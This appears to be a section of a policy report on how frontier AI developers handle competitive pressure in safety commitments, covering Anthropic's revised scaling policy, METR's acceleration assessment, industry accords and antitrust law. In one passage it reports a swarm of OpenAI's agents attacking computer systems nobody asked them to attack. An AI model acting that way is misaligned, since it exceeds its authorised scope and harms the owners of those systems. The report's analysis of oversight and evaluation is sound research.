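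Even if the next model qualifies, Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), which makes the first scenario hard to trigger. The second would require strong evidence that all the close competitors can contain the risk. The most natural reading is therefore that the decision did not commit Anthropic to any delay.

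This could change if Anthropic pulls ahead. If it started three months ahead of a rival and then improved at twice the old pace while the rival kept to the old one, its lead after six months would be worth nine months of progress at the old pace. The first scenario might then apply. The filing doesn't show whether Anthropic's rivals are accelerating too.

Anthropic makes these decisions itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. The officer also interprets the policy when its meaning is a matter of judgement. The two then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.

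The rules are stricter if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks anyway. The board and the trust must then explicitly approve the risk report. If Anthropic also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These rules should make it harder to use marginal risk as a casual excuse, but they still leave the decision with people whose company benefits from going ahead.

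### Evidence that could help rivals

On 5 November the outside evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the work, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

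The estimate is imprecise for a threshold of exactly two. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

People who had seen much of the same evidence also disagreed about when Anthropic crossed the threshold. In its public August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that METR calculated an implied factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

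Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She concluded from the published version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November, and she estimated how much faster its researchers would have to be working as a result. Capability depends on computing power and methods, so if the overall pace of progress doubles without faster growth in computing power, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as people, so under a simple assumption the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner, which raises her guess to about ten times. Cotra calls this very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

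She doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped Anthropic up as much. If she is roughly right, a rival without equally good internal models could not catch up by hiring.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on the removed evidence.

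Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how it sped up its research could help others do the same. But the secrecy also protects its commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material a company without commercial motives would have withheld. Zinner reports that the redactions also covered forecasts for future models, and a decision based on expected progress depends on such forecasts.

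The redactions also create a problem for the competitor scenarios, because Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. If rivals withhold evidence for the same reason Anthropic gave, Anthropic will seldom have enough to trigger the promise, and a rival that wanted to make a similar promise about Anthropic would face the same problem. According to the appendix, such commitments work better when developers invest in "legible" demonstrations of safety.

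An evaluator with access to several companies could get round this by telling each one whether the others meet an agreed standard, without revealing how. Fudenberg and Koh proposed something similar, with METR or a similar organisation tracking progress inside companies. The November assessment shows that a company will give an evaluator access, but it covered only one company.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

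OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 deals with careless rivals by letting OpenAI relax its own standards. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements, on four conditions:

1. It first confirms rigorously that the risks in the world have changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
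4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

This resembles version 2 of Anthropic's policy more than version 3. The trigger is also easier to observe, because anyone can see that a rival has released a model, while Anthropic has to forecast what its rivals are about to develop in private.

The fourth condition requires little, because OpenAI only has to be more careful than the developer that prompted the change. If every company had the same clause, all of them could end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one. The third condition is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met and considers only its own adjustment. Five companies could each decide that they were adding no meaningful risk and still add a good deal together.

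The third condition should also be harder to meet for loss of control than for help with weapons because, as Williams and colleagues describe, the two risks add up differently.

Google DeepMind took a position close to Anthropic's present one a year earlier, in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It noted that some safeguards are worth much less to society if only one company adopts them. It therefore presented these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. This approach is realistic about what one company can achieve, but if every company waits for the others, none will adopt the safeguards.

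Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also published in February 2025, sets thresholds that depend on whether a model would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already makes the attack possible, Meta's model can hardly be unique in enabling it, however much it helps. Meta would not have to announce that it was lowering its standard, because the model would still meet the standard as defined.

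In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI weighed benefits against risks in general terms. It gave the example of a model that could help hackers a great deal but might still be worth releasing if it helped defenders more. A company can consider its rivals' models in such a calculation without a specific clause about them, and outsiders would find it hard to tell how much those models affected the decision.

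These four texts predate Anthropic's rewrite, so they cannot show how other companies reacted to it. Companies also revise such policies often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

### Lost trust and greater candour

Critics of version 3.0 argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and had made future agreements harder, both among companies and with governments. Defenders replied that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. Both sides can be right, since rivals get little assurance from a promise that a company may withdraw when they fall short, but many people evidently believed the 2023 policy was a firmer commitment.

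GovAI, the research institute that published Williams and colleagues' work on marginal risk, cautiously argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. It welcomes the new risk reports and the public list of safety goals, but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting. It worries most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. GovAI thinks that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how the others react.

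The extra reporting has already had some value. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's first risk report and found that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the section relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk. Reviewers could not find such a flaw if a company published only its decision.

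Anthropic has also met some of its public goals. One was to find ways round its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. That counts in its favour, although Anthropic chose the goal, intended it to be achievable and judged the result.

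GovAI's worry about imitation follows from Anthropic's own account of its influence. Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top" and points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Governments were pressing companies for such policies at about the same time, so Anthropic's policy was not the only influence.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way Anthropic influences its rivals. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If rivals follow Anthropic when it raises its standards, some may also follow when it withdraws a promise, and it would be odd for the company to claim the first effect while dismissing the second.

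Amodei concedes that leading the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the added safety is not worth the added speed if even the best current practices are inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but says the example is less powerful from there. Neither measures how much the leader's example speeds up the field or improves safety, though their disagreement depends on both.

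### Promises and conduct

A written policy cannot show what a company will do when the policy becomes hard to follow. Anthropic activated stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 and has described them as feasible at a reasonable cost. It rewrote the policy before it reached the levels at which it expected the safeguards to be much harder. This is equally consistent with an honest company responding to the facts and with one that keeps its promises only while they are easy to keep.

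Companies also fall short in small ways that outsiders would not notice. In a review of its first year under the policy, still posted on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which can make the model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It now promises to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good.

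A developer can also be stricter than its policy requires. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to protect it better against theft and improve its alignment. Lotz reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, it gave up almost half its lead. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay may grow if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January.

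This six-week delay is better evidence that Anthropic is willing to hold back alone than anything in the appendix, since none of the three scenarios there clearly required it to. The delay is also in tension with version 3.0's argument that a lone pause could make the world less safe, though six weeks is a much smaller step than stopping until the risk is contained. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster, but a single day's price is weak evidence of what restraint costs, and some investors may have taken the news as a sign that the next model would be powerful.

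Press accounts differ on how much Anthropic has stopped. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Lotz describes a delay in training one model. The difference matters to rivals because a company that pauses release can keep improving its models in private, whereas delaying training limits how it can improve them.

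Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. For the whole industry, he proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, according to Nolan. The two rules may not cover the same models, and Anthropic calls its own version experimental. Still, comparing them gives a rough idea of how much less a company will do alone than it would accept if its rivals had to do it too. Anthropic's wait is between about a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei proposed for the industry.

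## Attempts at joint restraint and the laws that affect them

If a company would wait longer provided its rivals had to wait too, it can seek an agreement with them or a law that binds them all. Frontier developers have pursued both since 2023. Their agreements so far cover testing, publishing and sharing information, but none limits how fast a company may develop AI. An agreement on speed would be legally risky, because competition law is partly meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

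### Voluntary agreements

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about exploitable flaws in their models, threats of misuse, and worrying new capabilities. The agreement does not require members to delay a model, and outsiders cannot tell how much the members share. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer belonged to the Forum at the time.

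That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models with some safeguards relaxed and published the results. Both companies had already released the models, so the tests could not have prevented a dangerous release.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety policy by the next summit, in February 2025, defining the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

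This is a stronger promise than anything in the Forum's agreement, but each company sets its own level and can change it. Compliance was also patchy. METR counted 12 companies with published policies in March 2025, so eight of the 20 signatories had missed the deadline. That month, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which the company denied.

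The newest agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord has no legal force, and Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

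Rivals have the expertise to police each other and a motive to find real faults, but also a motive to exaggerate those faults if doing so would delay a competitor.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" is

*Pacing the Frontier* is an open letter that employees of frontier companies published on 28 July 2026. Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. It does not call on any company to slow down now. Amodei used the letter's title for his own, more detailed plan in September.

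The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta AI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The letter now has 1,171 names, slightly fewer than the total given in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Developers in an assurance game need that kind of shared expectation. But employees who added comments did so in a personal capacity, and a chief scientist's signature does not commit the company.

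Anthropic had gone further as a company in June. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. An article in Lawfare quotes Anthropic as expecting that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This commitment is conditional, and the word "expect" leaves Anthropic some room to change its mind.

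By the end of July, industry leaders were converging on the view that no single company could afford to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for acting soon. AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

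1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

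Anthropic committed only to the first step and called on governments to require it of other companies. Amodei compares this step to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had.

### How the other companies answered

The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all endorsed the essay within nine hours of its publication on 12 September (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The table draws on *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani 2026), which collected the main responses over the next few days.

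| Company | Response to a coordinated slowdown | Specific step |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman agrees, and accepts that safety measures have significant costs | Will give evaluators the same access as Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis supports the direction but thinks the details need work | Proposes a standards body that the industry would fund |
| xAI | Elon Musk agrees | Suggests that rivals review each other's new models for a week or two |
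| Microsoft | Satya Nadella welcomes deliberate pacing, but not under the control of a few companies | Likes the idea of embedded evaluators |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg thinks each company should ensure its own safety | None |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang thinks market forces are enough | None |

The only step that two companies had both promised was to give evaluators access. This could matter a lot, since most agreements in the race models depend on each side seeing what the other is doing. But evaluators can check compliance with a limit only once someone has set it, and Berkowitz notes that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" means.

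Zuckerberg argued that companies already face "significant liability" for harm and can each move at whatever pace safety requires. But liability only weakly deters harm too large for a company to pay for.

People who have publicly supported restraint have not always acted accordingly. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He had founded xAI earlier that month. No major developer paused. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

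Sceptics also suspected the companies' motives this time. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their proposal was an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour or an election stunt. Anthropic later decided to delay training by six weeks, which partly meets his challenge. Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

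Others thought Anthropic was still moving far too fast. The Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) on 18 November, two months after Amodei called for restraint.

### Agreements between rivals under American law

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, as illegal "per se", so companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with the benefits. If two developers agreed to delay the release of their next models by six months, a court might well treat the agreement as a limit on output.

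Even under the rule of reason, preventing a catastrophe might not count as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on engineers bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would produce unsafe buildings. The Court refused to weigh that argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason to doubt that agencies are allowed to trade competition for safety at all. Developers would probably have to argue that their agreement helps competition, for example by making customers confident enough to buy AI.

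The closest historical cases involve carmakers. In 1969 the US government accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike AI developers holding back technology that might be dangerous, these companies held back technology that would have protected the public. The cases still show that rivals can break the law by agreeing to slow a technology down, even if they never discuss prices.

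Sharing safety information carries much less antitrust risk. If one company warns another about a way to bypass a model's safeguards, neither has to sell less or charge more. Courts would normally apply the rule of reason, and the benefits are easy to explain. The risk grows if the companies discuss launch dates, prices or planned investment, but a developer deciding whether to wait for a rival needs such information. Sharing it through an outside evaluator could reduce the risk.

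Companies already have some legal protection for joint work:

- Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, joint research ventures and standards bodies get the rule of reason. If they notify the government, they also owe only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. But the act excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research, so it suits joint testing better than a joint slowdown.
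- A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces competition law, can give advisory opinions.
- Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and give participants a defence against antitrust claims.

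Lawyers disagree about whether this is enough. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Felstead (2025) worries in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an investigation may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. A March 2026 article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the FTC reinstate and update their guidance to assure companies that good-faith safety research would be judged under the rule of reason.

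Guidance would help most with testing and information sharing. A joint pause, such as the one Alaga and Schuett propose, is a harder case, and a letter from one administration would not stop customers or a later administration from suing.

### The lawsuit and the request for an exemption

Nine days after Amodei's essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit. (SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI.) The suit alleges that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers.

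The plaintiffs have to prove that an agreement existed, since companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately. The rapid series of public endorsements might help them. But the statements contained no dates, limits or penalties, and OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic concerned evaluators rather than output. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers got worse models than they otherwise would have.

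Meta is not a defendant, and Constantin (2026) observes in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that Zuckerberg's reasons for refusing to join now resemble the plaintiffs' case against his rivals. Competition law therefore gives a company another reason to stay out of a safety agreement, besides the commercial advantage of not slowing down.

Amodei wanted a narrow waiver that would let rivals discuss safety, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a later request for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" accuses the companies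 of wanting to protect their market position. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that shut out competitors. Another thought developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to prevent serious harm, so the government should regulate them directly instead of helping them make agreements.

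### European competition law

The EU's ban on restrictive agreements, Article 101 of its founding treaty, fits a slowdown even more closely because its examples of forbidden agreements include those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement can be exempt if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Developers could argue that safer AI is a better product, but a joint slowdown might restrict competition on what matters most in the market.

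Companies must judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. Constantin notes that the Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors is for sustainability standards. The Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions. An American waiver would not protect a company in Europe, where fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

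### Laws that bind every developer

A statute avoids most of these problems, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. Companies may also campaign together for a statute, because American courts protect joint appeals to the government even when the companies would profit from the result. A letter like "Pacing the Frontier" is therefore much safer legally than a private agreement to do what it describes.

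| Rule | Disclosure | Safeguards | Delay | Rivals outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety policy, reports on new models, serious incidents | Those in the company's own policy | None | Companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less face fewer duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | Those in the company's own policy | None | Smaller companies |
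| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Technical documents and serious incidents | Testing, risk reduction and security | No fixed wait, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Companies that do not offer models in the EU |
| EU code of practice, which is voluntary | Safety framework and model reports, sent to the Commission | More detailed versions of the Act's duties | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable | Companies that have not signed |
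| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from 2025 | Information for federal testers | None directly | No deployment without taking part in federal testing | Companies that do not deploy in the United States |

SB 53 gives voluntary policies some legal force. A large developer that breaks its own published policy faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Developers can still change their policies if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. The penalty makes breaking a policy more expensive, but it may also encourage companies to promise less.

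The penalty is also very small. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes, so a fine of that size could hardly outweigh the gain from an early release. The EU AI Act allows fines for developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, the maximum would be $1.2 billion.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. The sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI have since urged developers to agree on a common pace, which those laws do not impose.

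The EU code comes closest to a legally required delay. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and they must explain their reasoning to the Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act but can show its compliance in another way.

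The EU AI Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. A developer that uses a powerful model only for its own research outside Europe may therefore face few of the Act's duties. This gap is serious if the greatest danger comes from AI that speeds up AI research.

### Proposals before Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced model without taking part in federal testing. Over a year, that would be at least $365 million, a far stronger deterrent than California's penalty. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

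The companies have their own proposals. In June, Amodei called for the government to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). OpenAI published a federal framework at about the same time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI had described in detail how federal law would override state laws, but had given much less detail on how to measure danger, where to set thresholds and who would do the testing. If Congress overrode state laws before anyone had worked out those details, developers could end up with fewer binding rules than they have now.

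Hassabis's standards body would follow the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. That organisation has power because the law requires most brokers to join it and a federal agency supervises it. An AI body without similar legal backing could do little about a company that refused to join.

None of these statutes sets a date before which nobody may develop a given level of capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls setting such dates "pacing" and offers tentative proposals for doing it through domestic regulation.

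### Rivals in other countries

Amodei accepts that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead over China without falling behind. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese companies maintain theirs. After 12 months, the Americans have made six months of progress and their lead is gone. A gentler slowdown would last longer but would still delay American progress by only six months in total before the lead disappeared. This assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on copying American models. If it does, Chinese companies would slow down too.

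Amodei therefore suggests several levels of international agreement. He thinks governments could most easily agree to ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expects it would be harder to agree on testing all powerful models before release, and harder still to agree on a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. He compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each country able to deter the other. But those treaties relied heavily on satellites, which could count missile silos. A satellite can see a data centre but not what its chips are computing, and the employees' statement "Pacing the Frontier" says the world still lacks the tools to control the pace of AI development.
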